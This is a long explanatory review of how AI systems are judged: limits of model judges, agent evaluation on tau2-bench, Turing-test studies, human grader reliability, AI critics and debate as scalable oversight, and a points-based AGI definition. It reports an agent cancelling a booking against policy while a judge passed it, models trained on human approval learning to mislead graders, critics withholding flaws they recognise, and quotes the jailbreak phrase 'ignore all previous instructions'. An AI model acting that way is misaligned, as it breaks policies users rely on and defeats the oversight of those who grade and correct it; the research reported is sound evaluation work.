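The term r² is the share of the variation in the true verdicts that the judge's verdicts can predict. The tester can nearly eliminate the uncertainty from that share by averaging over enough cheap judge verdicts. Only expert labels provide information about the remaining share, 1 − r². Adding judge verdicts can therefore make an estimate at most as precise as one from 1/(1 − r²) times as many expert labels, and no other method that is right on average can do better.

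With r = 0.6, r² is 0.36, so the tester needs 64 per cent as many labels, or 640 instead of 1,000. With r = 0.9, she needs 190. These numbers are the same whether the judge grades a hundred thousand answers or a hundred million.

The correlation can't be high if the judge is no more accurate than the system it tests. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge gets 90 of its 100 verdicts right. In the best case, the judge correctly fails all ten bad answers but also fails ten good ones, so half of its "fail" verdicts are false alarms. The correlation is then r = 0.67 and r² is 0.44, which reduces the number of labels needed from 1,000 to 556. If the judge misses some of the bad answers instead, the correlation is lower. If the system and the judge are both right 99 per cent of the time, the best case is 505 labels. As their shared accuracy rises further, the number approaches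 500 but never falls below it.

The main result of Dorner and colleagues is that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no such correction can save more than half of the labels. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the saving was usually smaller. It exceeded half only when the best models at the time judged much weaker ones.

The theorem supports the claim that a judge needs the ability it tests, but the ability that matters is grading. A judge that can't factor numbers but can multiply them will grade factorisations almost perfectly, so the limit will hardly affect it. The theorem also applies to any other cheap source of verdicts. If a company pays casual workers to grade medical advice, and they are right no more often than the system being tested, their verdicts can't cut the number of labels needed from doctors by more than half, though that can still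 save a lot of money if doctors charge $500 an hour.

Model judges aren't always cheap, however. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, describe tests at the software company EPAM in which models converted database code from one system to another. In one test, 1,802 calls to the judges cost more than twice as much as the conversion. One judge also changed its verdict on 16.2 per cent of the items when the researchers repeated the question, although they had reduced the random variation in its output as far as the settings allowed.

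### Ranking systems by their correct answers

Marking answers only as right or wrong no longer distinguishes the top systems on a saturated benchmark. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions, tests whether a model judge can still tell these systems apart by how they reach their correct answers.

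They recreated the situation with past models, so that they could check the judge's predictions:

1. They sorted models by the half-year of their release. To predict the ability of the eight models from one half-year, a judge could use the seven or eight reference models from the half-year before, whose ability was known.
2. They counted a question as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly.
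3. They set the remaining, harder questions aside and used them to measure each model's true ability, with a statistical method that takes account of how difficult each question is.
4. They gave the judge transcripts from up to 100 saturated questions, and only from models that had answered correctly. A transcript includes the model's visible reasoning and its use of tools as well as the final answer.

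The judge was one of the three strongest reference models, so it was older than the models it judged. The researchers told the judge that both transcripts reached the correct solution and that one came from a more capable model. It had to explain in a few sentences which one that was and then answer 1 or 2. The researchers ran every comparison with the transcripts in both orders.

To turn these choices into an estimate of ability, they first had the judge compare reference models with each other, which showed how often it picked the better one for a given difference in ability. If a new model wins w of n comparisons with a reference model, its log odds of winning are

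log((w + 1) / (n − w + 1))

If a new model wins 30 of 40 comparisons with a reference model, adding one to both its wins and its losses gives log odds of log(31/11), or about 1.04. If comparisons among the reference models show that one unit of ability corresponds to 2 in log odds, the new model is about 0.52 units better than that reference model. The final estimate is a weighted average over all the reference models and benchmarks.

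The researchers also had the judge rate single transcripts from 1 to 10, where 3 stood for an average person and 6 for the top 1 per cent. As a baseline, they predicted that every new model would be as able as the average reference model, since scores of 100 per cent give no other information. The table shows the mean squared error of the three methods for the 16 models released from mid-2025 to mid-2026.

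| Field | Baseline | Rating one transcript | Comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

Comparing transcripts reduced the error by a factor of about 5.3. Within individual fields, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through many steps and leave long records. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better on average than old ones. But neither the ratings nor simple measurements such as transcript length beat it reliably, so the comparisons must contain information that those measures lack.

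This is good evidence against the strong form of the argument, that a judge must be at least as capable as the system it judges. In coding, the judge for early 2026 was Kimi K2 Thinking, and six of the eight models it judged were more capable by the study's measure. It still placed them accurately, and its errors did not grow as the new models moved further ahead of the strongest reference model. But the judge had a lot of help, because an answer key had already removed the wrong answers and the reference models' abilities provided a scale.

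Some of the judge's verdicts may have required little understanding. In one example, about the energy levels of a simple quantum system, a weak model, gpt-oss-20b, recalled the standard result in 722 characters, and a stronger one, GLM-5.2, derived it in 2,141. The judge chose GLM-5.2 whichever answer came first and praised its rigour, but didn't notice that the derivation gave the sum of two squares as 1 instead of 2. When it rated the transcripts separately, it missed the error again and gave both a 6. It had picked the stronger model because that model gave a derivation, without checking whether the derivation was correct. A developer could exploit this by training a weak model to write long derivations.

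The judges did much worse on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers released the first large group of these models in early 2025, while the judges and reference models were ordinary chat models from late 2024. In mathematics, the judge's mean squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models of early 2025 and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The judge underrated all five by 2.1 to 3 units, more than the gap between the best and worst of the late-2024 models. Hiding the reasoning text cut the error to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text explains at most part of the failure.

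The researchers predicted the scientific ability of the early-2026 models less accurately when they used older judges and reference models. The error was 0.25 with a set from late 2025, 0.47 with one from early 2025, and 10.39 with one from 2023. When they tested models from both before and after a given set, the error grew with distance in time in both directions, and older models were no easier to judge than newer ones. These results fit the strong form less well than Dolgikh's thesis that a judge has trouble with systems unlike it, whether or not they are more able. The larger errors with older sets would seem to support the strong form if taken alone, since the older judges were also weaker.

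The results also depend on how the researchers defined saturation. Under their main definition, the weaker models could still fail some of the saturated questions. When they kept only questions that every model had solved, the error of the comparisons rose from about a fifth of the baseline's to about half. Relative to the baseline, the error stayed much lower in coding and cybersecurity than in mathematics and science, and in science it slightly exceeded the baseline's. This stricter condition is closer to what a tester faces when a benchmark is fully saturated.

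### Judges of agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, and its transcript may not show clearly what it did. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested judges on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline or shop customers and can change records in a database. The benchmark scores the agent by comparing the final state of the database with a correct one that the benchmark's makers prepared. A real airline has no such answer key for each call, so companies often have a model judge read the conversation.

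In one case, a customer asks to cancel a booking, and the airline's policy doesn't allow it. The agent cancels the booking anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The benchmark's scoring fails the agent because the booking should still be in the database, but the judge passes the agent.

Im ran 2,160 such conversations. When the judge saw the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Im also had two people label 120 of the conversations independently, and they confirmed 11 in which the agent made a change that the policy prohibited. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on how much of the policy and the transcript it could read.

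A rule that used no model caught all 11 cases. It checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether a change had occurred. The rule is very crude, and it would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong booking when a cancellation was due. It also needs an answer key entry for every task. But in these cases, knowing whether the database should have changed was more useful than being able to follow the conversation, which weakens the claim that good judging is mainly a matter of ability.

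Without that fact, the judge's ability did matter. A stronger model wrongly passed only 6 of the 11. When Im also gave it the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. It became stricter but no better at telling forbidden changes from permitted ones.

Im cites other studies that point the same way. Norman and colleagues found judges that repeated their verdicts more than 95 per cent of the time but were systematically biased. Mohammadi found that judges noticed only 45 per cent of the defects in an agent's steps when its final answer was correct. Verma and colleagues found that judges of agents' tool use lost accuracy 1.5 times as fast without an answer key, which agrees with Krumdick and colleagues' finding on reference answers.

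The answer key isn't always right either. Rabinovich and colleagues found that in the airline part of tau2-bench, 8 to 17 per cent of the agents' changes broke the policy even though the final database matched the correct one. The benchmark passes those agents, but a judge that read the policy carefully might fail them.

### Judges of AI scientists

An agent can give a correct answer that its data don't support, and the transcript may not reveal this. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested agents that analyse biological data, mainly with 18 questions about the activity of genes in single cells. One question asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted the right gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway because it was the only option left, and it received full marks.

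To find out how common this was, they made several versions of the data for each question. One changed only irrelevant details, such as the order of the cells. Another removed the evidence, and a third reversed it so that the data supported a different answer. They then ran the same agent on every version. If the evidence is removed, an agent that relies on the data should change its answer or say that the data don't settle the question. If the evidence is reversed, it should switch to the new answer.

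The agents built on Claude models were right 95 per cent of the time with the original data and 83 per cent of the time with no data. They gave the right answer and also responded properly to both changes, removing the data and reversing the evidence, in only 41 per cent of cases. Prior knowledge seems to explain much of this. On ten of the tasks, hiding gene names raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58 to 93 per cent.

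A reference answer can also mislead a model judge. Judges could reward answers that ignored the changed evidence because the researchers had given them the original answer key, as a benchmark would, and that key was wrong for the reversed data.

A more able judge would not solve the underlying problem. Zhang and Li prove this with two imaginary agents that behave identically on the original data, writing the same code and explanations. If the data changed, one would follow the new evidence and the other would repeat its old answer. A judge who sees only the original run has the same information about both agents, so neither a language model nor a human expert could tell them apart.

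This counts against the idea that understanding an answer is enough to judge the ability behind it. Telling the two agents apart requires another run on altered data, and someone has to think of the alteration. Zhang and Li devised the alterations by hand for each question and chose a statistic in advance to confirm that every edit had the intended effect. They could do this for only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions, and they dropped four of those because the original data didn't support the official answer.

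## Human judges, alone and with AI help

Testers usually calibrate model judges against people, so people's mistakes become part of the standard. For most open-ended work, nobody knows how common those mistakes are, because there is no better verdict to check human judgments against. The Turing test is an exception because the tester knows which player is the machine.

### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

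*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used Turing's three-player design. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The participants were 126 students in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies.

The outcome depended heavily on the system's instructions. Some versions were instructed to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With this persona, GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73 per cent of its games, and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent. Without it, they passed in 36 and 38 per cent respectively. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, passed in 23 per cent.

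Interrogators did worse than chance against GPT-4.5 with its persona, and adding more judges of the same kind would not have helped. If three interrogators each have a 27 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right only 18 per cent of the time. Voting helps when mistakes are random, but these interrogators were consistently wrong in the same direction. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a machine can match their idea of human writing better than a real person does.

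Oktar, Okur and Turkan (2020) describe an earlier chatbot, Eugene Goostman, whose persona helped it convince a third of 30 judges at a 2014 competition that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for answers that made no sense. They also describe the opposite error, in which judges take a human player for a machine because the person doesn't bother to act naturally.

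Few interrogators asked the sort of question that Turing had in mind. In the published version of their study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen report that interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model disregard its instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because the models' training text contains many descriptions of experiences such as being in love. It isn't clear whether the bizarre messages and jailbreaks exposed the machines or whether skilful interrogators just happened to use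 them.

These results are poor evidence of how well people judge intelligence, because the interrogators mostly judged style. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. The results do show that people can be confidently and systematically wrong about a system that was prepared for their test.

### More time

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that rigid turn-taking and limits on message length hide weaknesses that a free conversation would reveal, and that a machine can pass such a simple version because people do badly at it. Jones and Bergen tested part of this objection by repeating the five-minute experiment with fifteen-minute games, in which players exchanged nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 passed for the human in 59 per cent of its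 games, Llama in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) let Finnish judges ask anything and take as long as they liked, and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers expected the machine to fail because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written Finnish that a model mostly learns from. They let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions and added only that its answers should be about as long as the human player's. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

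The judges' reasons explain part of this. In one game the judge asked what advice each player would give their ten-year-old self, and based the verdict on a missing comma and a colloquial word form, the Finnish equivalent of "gonna". Judges relied on language in this way in 58 of their 178 round-by-round assessments, and in those assessments wrong verdicts clearly outnumbered right ones. They did better when they probed the known limits of language models, but they did so in only 24 assessments. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, but the results suggest that an hour of questioning helps little when the judge relies on the wrong clues.

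### Models in the interrogator's seat

A judge who only reads a conversation can't ask follow-up questions. To measure how this affects accuracy, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, used 500 transcripts from an earlier two-player Turing test, in which each interrogator talked to one player and said whether it was a person or a machine. Students who read the transcripts were right 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for the original interrogators. The students came from a different population, so the missing follow-up questions may not account for the whole difference.

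Rathi and colleagues also had two language models judge the transcripts, a version of the inverted test that Watt had proposed. GPT-4 was right 36.4 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4 per cent, whereas random guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. GPT-4's verdicts did separate people from machines, but in the wrong direction, so reversing them all would have made them right 63.6 per cent of the time. It called the best machine player human in 71 per cent of cases and real people human in 35 per cent.

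Newer models do much better. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Each pair contained one conversation with a person and one with a machine, and the judge had to say which was which. The table shows how often the judges were right and how much the persona mattered.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
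|---|---|---|---|
| Original human interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |

GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical traces of language models, beat them all with 89.4 per cent accuracy, and the persona hardly affected its results. This is close to what Hernández-Orallo hoped for when he recommended looking for unintelligent machine judges that can tell people from machines. But GPTZero had learned to detect only the writing of language models, so it was right only 59 per cent of the time about ELIZA, which doesn't write like one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised ELIZA every time.

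The comparison favors the machine judges in two ways. They are newer than the systems they judged, so they may have been trained on text those systems produced. They also worked from questions that people had asked. On this evidence, a machine can draw a better conclusion from a human interrogation than the interrogator does, but the transcripts don't show whether it would have asked good questions itself.

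If a judge can't tell a machine from a person, there may be no difference to find, or the judge may have missed it. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities. They collected written answers from people and GPT models to questions about short stories involving irony, deception and misunderstandings. More than 3,800 people then saw one answer of each kind and had to identify the human or the machine. GPT-4 and GPT-5 did the same task.

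Zhao and colleagues tested whether GPT-5's answers differed from human ones by training a simple statistical model on features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. The model distinguished the two with 92.5 per cent accuracy, so the text contained clues that people mostly failed to use. On a scale where 0 means guessing, people scored between 1.1 and 1.4 when judging GPT-4's answers, but only between 0.3 and 0.8 when judging GPT-5's. GPT-5 scored about 2 when judging GPT-5's answers.

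The same analysis shows how a judge can fall below chance. When GPT-4 had to find the human answer, it tended to pick the longer one, but GPT-4's answers were longer than people's. The reasons people gave fairly closely matched the features that predicted their choices, while GPT-5's explanations matched only in part. A tester therefore can't assume that a model judge's explanation describes how it reached its verdict.

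### Grading expert work

Telling people from machines is an unusual task, and graders might be more reliable when they assess work in their own field. Peer review offers a test. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees decide on the same 166 papers. They disagreed about 43, or 26 per cent. An agreement rate of 74 per cent sounds respectable, but both committees were rejecting most papers. If each had accepted 22.5 per cent at random, they would have disagreed about

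2 × 0.225 × 0.775 = 0.35

or 35 per cent of papers. The experts had removed only about a quarter of the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, returned to it in 2021 in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. The experts in GDPval likewise agreed most often about the weakest models, so people seem to be least reliable where the strongest systems need them.

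Features that have little to do with quality also sway graders. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) found in *Does style matter?* that length influenced votes more than any other feature of style they measured. Correcting for style changed several models' ranks. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive answers sounded, which changed how many factual errors people thought the answers contained.

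Confident, fluent answers mislead graders most when the graders can't check the content. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on human approval, a common method. They gave people between three and ten minutes to assess answers about a long text or a programming problem. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks but much better at convincing the graders. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. Nobody had told the models to deceive, but the training rewarded whatever graders approved of, including errors they couldn't detect in the time they had. The weak form of the argument about a judge's ability therefore applies to people as much as to models.

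### Choosing better judges

Most of these judges were ordinary volunteers or people in a hurry, and a serious test could choose better ones. If specialists can reliably tell a machine from a person and students can't, then the machine and the person do differ, and the students' failure shows only that they couldn't detect the difference.

The best quantitative support for this reply comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*. They paid readers to label 300 articles as human or machine writing. Five readers who had no special training but often used language models for their own writing got 299 right by majority vote, even though some of the machine articles had been run through software meant to disguise them. However, an article gives a reader far more text than a short chat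 does, and none of these readers conversed with a machine.

Evidence from conversation tests on whether judges' experience or background matters is mixed. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), interrogators who knew more about language models or had played more games were more accurate. The newer study found no consistent effect of knowledge, chatbot use, age or education, and its organisers left tests with experts to other researchers. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5, people who used chatbots more were better at picking out the machine's answer but no better at picking out the human's. Short training seems to help little. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark and colleagues, 2021), untrained readers received instructions and examples, and their accuracy at spotting text by GPT-3 rose from about 50 per cent to at most 55.

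Under a 2025 proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, the test would have two phases. The first would identify the people who judge best, and only they would judge the machines in the second. The first phase has to be long enough to distinguish skill from luck. If 200 people with no skill each judge ten games, about 11 will get at least eight right by chance. A second set of games would show that most of those 11 had been lucky.

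Selecting judges carefully has limits even when it works. The readers who spotted 299 of 300 articles could recognise machine writing, but that does not show they could grade a proof or a diagnosis. Testers need a specialist in each field to do that. Even specialists are inconsistent, as METR found when maintainers rejected patches that their own projects had once accepted. And once a system knows more than every available specialist, no judge will be able to find all its mistakes unaided.

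### A model that points out flaws

The simplest AI help for a human judge is a critic, a model that looks for faults in an answer and describes them to the judge.

1. The system being tested answers a question.
2. The critic receives the question and the answer, and lists specific faults, such as "line 14 divides by zero when the list is empty".
3. The grader looks at line 14 and decides whether the complaint is right.
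4. The grader gives a verdict on the whole answer.

An AI can help a human judge by pointing out possible flaws, because a flaw that may take an hour to find can be checked in a minute. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using summaries of short texts. Graders who saw a model's criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than those who worked alone, including some that people had deliberately hidden in misleading summaries.

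McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). To train the critic, they had contractors insert bugs into code and describe each one as if they had just discovered it. Because the researchers knew where these bugs were, they could check whether the critic found them. The critic caught more bugs than people OpenAI paid to review code, and for bugs that occurred naturally, graders preferred its comments to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

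An invented example shows why the human reviewer still matters. Suppose 30 of 100 programs contain a serious bug, and a reviewer working alone finds 15 of them. An AI critic flags 24 of the 30, but also flags 20 of the 70 sound programs. If the reviewer checks each complaint carefully, she can catch all 24 and pass every sound program. If she accepts every complaint without checking, she will fail 20 sound programs. She may also stop looking for bugs herself and miss bugs in some of the six faulty programs the critic overlooked, including ones she would have found alone.

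### Two models argue before a judge

A critic may be wrong, and it doesn't help a grader who can't tell whether its complaint is correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a remedy in *AI safety via debate*. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. This gives each model an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose a judge must decide whether Dana can end her lease on 31 March without paying a penalty. The lease is 60 pages long, and the judge has not read it. Both debaters have the lease and Dana's correspondence, and the judge can look up any passage they quote.

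1. The first model argues that she can. It quotes clause 14, which lets a tenant leave without penalty on two months' written notice, and shows that Dana posted her notice on 28 January.
2. The second model argues that she can't. It accepts clause 14 but quotes a definition on page 52, under which notice starts on the day the landlord receives it.
3. The first model replies that a letter posted on 28 January would normally arrive by the end of the month.
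4. The second model produces the delivery receipt, dated 2 February.
5. The judge checks the definition and the receipt. Two months from 2 February is 2 April, so Dana's notice came too late for 31 March, and the second model wins.

The debaters found the clause, the exception and the receipt, so the judge only had to read two passages and count two months. Each reply also narrowed the dispute, from the whole lease to one definition and then to one date. But if the second model had overlooked page 52, the judge would have accepted a plausible argument for the wrong answer.

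In theory, a debate between two AI models can let a human judge settle a claim that is too large to check directly. For example, proving that White can force a win from some position in a board game requires a winning reply to everything Black might do. With 30 possible moves at each of the next 40 turns, the game could continue in 30^40, or about 10^59, ways, which is too many for any judge to check. In a debate, one model plays White and the other plays Black for a single game of 40 moves, and the judge only has to see who won. If both play perfectly, the result shows whether White could force a win.

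Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge who can only do quick checks, and who hears one unopposed argument, can settle the problems in NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. PSPACE includes NP and is probably much larger. The proof depends on perfect debaters, but real models make mistakes, and a strong debater can beat a weak one even when defending the wrong answer.

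In the first experiment, a judge program had to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two programs took turns revealing pixels to support different digits.

### Debate in experiments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debates between language models over questions about long stories. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not, but the debaters could quote passages, and a program checked whether each quotation was genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without any help. Weaker models acting as judges were correct 76 per cent of the time after a debate and 48 per cent without help. Judges also did better when the debaters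 were more persuasive, which is some evidence against the worry that debate rewards eloquence over accuracy.

The judges in this experiment were at a disadvantage because they had not read the story, and an honest debater could make up for much of that with one good quotation. In most tests of intelligence, the judge can read the whole answer but lacks the skill to assess it. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. In mathematics, coding and logic, where everyone saw the same problem, the results were mixed, and debate was sometimes no better than letting the judge answer alone. Debate consistently beat a format in which a single model argued for a randomly chosen answer, so having an opponent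 helped.

In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) compared models by having them debate each other. They took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and removed the wrong options. One model defended the official answer, and the other had to invent and defend an alternative. A judge model that didn't know the official answer could declare a winner or ask for another round, up to five rounds in total. If there was no winner after five rounds, the defender of the official answer won. Every pair of models debated every question twice, swapping roles the second time, and each model's score was the number of debates it won.

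This format makes memorised answers less useful. Cao and Zhao trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the test questions, and its score on the ordinary exam rose from 50 to 82 per cent. But it won only 46 per cent of its debates against its original version. Knowing the official answer was no advantage, because the defender always received it.

To see how much the judge mattered, Cao and Zhao ran a tournament between four models seven times, with a different judge each time. Six of the judges ranked the four models in the same order. One of the six was the small Llama model, which had scored 50 per cent on the exam, while the best debater had scored 70. The seventh and weakest judge, Mistral 7B, gave the four models 150, 151, 150 and 149 wins. They found that it kept failing to state its verdict in the required form, so the program gave the win to the defender by default. Each model defended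 the official answer in 150 debates, which is why the scores were almost equal. Mistral 7B's results therefore reflect its failure to follow instructions more than its ability to judge arguments.

The agreement of the other six counts against the strong form of the argument, but the test was not hard, because the four debaters' scores on the ordinary exam (70, 62, 38 and 34 per cent) already put them in the same order. Weaker judges also separated the debaters less clearly. With GPT-4o as judge, the best debater won 215 debates and the worst won 68, but with the small Llama model they won 167 and 127. Wrong verdicts do not change a ranking if they affect all the debaters equally, but anyone checking a particular answer needs the judge to be right about that answer.

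Cao and Zhao acknowledge that judges may favour persuasive debaters over correct ones, but argue that rhetoric matters less as questions get harder. They support this mainly by analogy with academic examiners. Wen and colleagues' results suggest the reverse, at least for a hurried judge who hears only one side.

### Trusting the helper

With help from critics or debaters, a judge no longer has to find the argument that settles a question, but she still has to follow it. Almost anyone could do that in the lease example. In a dispute about a proof in algebraic geometry, the decisive step might be one that only a few dozen people understand, and any other judge would have to guess who was right, even if both debaters were perfect mathematicians. Debaters can break a hard step into easier ones, as they did with the lease, but only into as many as the judge has the patience to follow.

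The judge also depends on what the helpers mention. Saunders and colleagues found signs that models could recognise flaws that they left out of their criticisms, so a short list of complaints doesn't mean that an answer is sound. Using two debaters gives some protection, because each is rewarded for reporting what the other leaves out, but it doesn't protect against flaws that both miss. Suppose a local law makes clause 14 of Dana's lease invalid, and both models miss it. They will argue competently about the delivery date, and the judge will never hear of the law. The similar errors that Goel and colleagues found make this a realistic danger even when the debaters come from different companies.

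A tester can measure part of this risk by planting faults, as McAleese and colleagues did. She can also give the judge a different kind of helper. GPTZero resisted the personas that fooled people and language models, while the language models recognised the chatbot that GPTZero missed. Hager and colleagues suggest testing a combination of the two.

On some questions, debaters can offer a judge little evidence. Two models could argue about whether the librarian's reply "Same shelf as yesterday" is a good joke about amnesia. They could point out that it implies an earlier visit, or that a listener might miss this. These arguments would help a judge who hadn't understood the joke. But neither model could produce evidence that settles whether the joke is good, and a judge who understood it and didn't laugh has no reason to change her verdict because a model explained it well.

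## From test scores to a claim of general intelligence

Once the judges have settled the grades, someone still has to interpret them. A correct answer doesn't show how the system reached it. A model that gives the right dose of a drug may have calculated it from the patient's weight, or it may have repeated the answer to the same case in its training data. Block's table of replies is the extreme case, because it produces every answer by looking it up.

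Suppose a tester thinks a system is equally likely to be generally intelligent or to have been prepared only for mathematics and coding. Either kind of system would do well in a mathematics exam, so a high score leaves the odds in favour of general intelligence at 1 to 1. She then asks it to plan a funeral, a task its developers never considered. If a general system would succeed 80 per cent of the time and a narrowly prepared one 20 per cent, a success raises the odds to 4 to 1. Successes in three unrelated fields, with the same chances in each, raise them to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1.

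She can multiply like this only if the three successes are separate pieces of evidence. If the fields are so similar that one shortcut works in all of them, the second and third successes add almost nothing. The tasks must therefore be varied as well as new to the system to support a claim of generality.

A tester needs a standard for doing well, and most researchers base it on human performance. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so an examiner can learn a lot about a person from a short test. But a tester can't assume that a machine that does well on one test will do well on others, as Chollet's example of chess programs shows.

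### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed adding up an AI's test scores to judge whether it has general intelligence. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test results correlate in people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

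| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
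| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability's points are divided among its parts. Reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2 points), induction (4), working out what other people know or believe (2), planning (1), and inferring an unstated rule from feedback (1). GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 on reasoning, losing two points on induction and one on inferring an unstated rule.

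A program could do this addition, but people do most of the work that comes before it. Hendrycks and colleagues define general intelligence through descriptions of tasks, and they stress that their definition is not a dataset or an automatic evaluation. Anyone can test a system on the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time. They expect this approach to last longer than a fixed dataset, and they advise testers to rephrase questions or write new ones in case developers have trained a model on the originals. Two testers may give the same system different scores, but Hendrycks and colleagues respond that readers can decide for themselves whether a grader's judgment is reasonable.

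Weighting the ten abilities equally is another choice. Hendrycks and colleagues did this to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If long-term memory storage counted for 40 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 38 per cent instead of 57. If the test left out vision, hearing and speed, GPT-5 would get 44 points out of 70, or 63 per cent.

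A sum also lets strengths make up for a missing ability. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90, yet it couldn't remember yesterday's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this problem and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. Taken literally, that comparison would mean reporting the lowest of the ten scores, which is 0 for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. The problem disappears at 100, which requires full marks in everything, but it matters for anyone who reads 57 as "more than halfway to AGI".

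Testing abilities separately is also meant to expose what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to make up for lacking another. A model that can't retain anything may reread a company's entire codebase every time it starts work, and a model with unreliable recall may search the web. Either might look generally capable in a short test. The researchers argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

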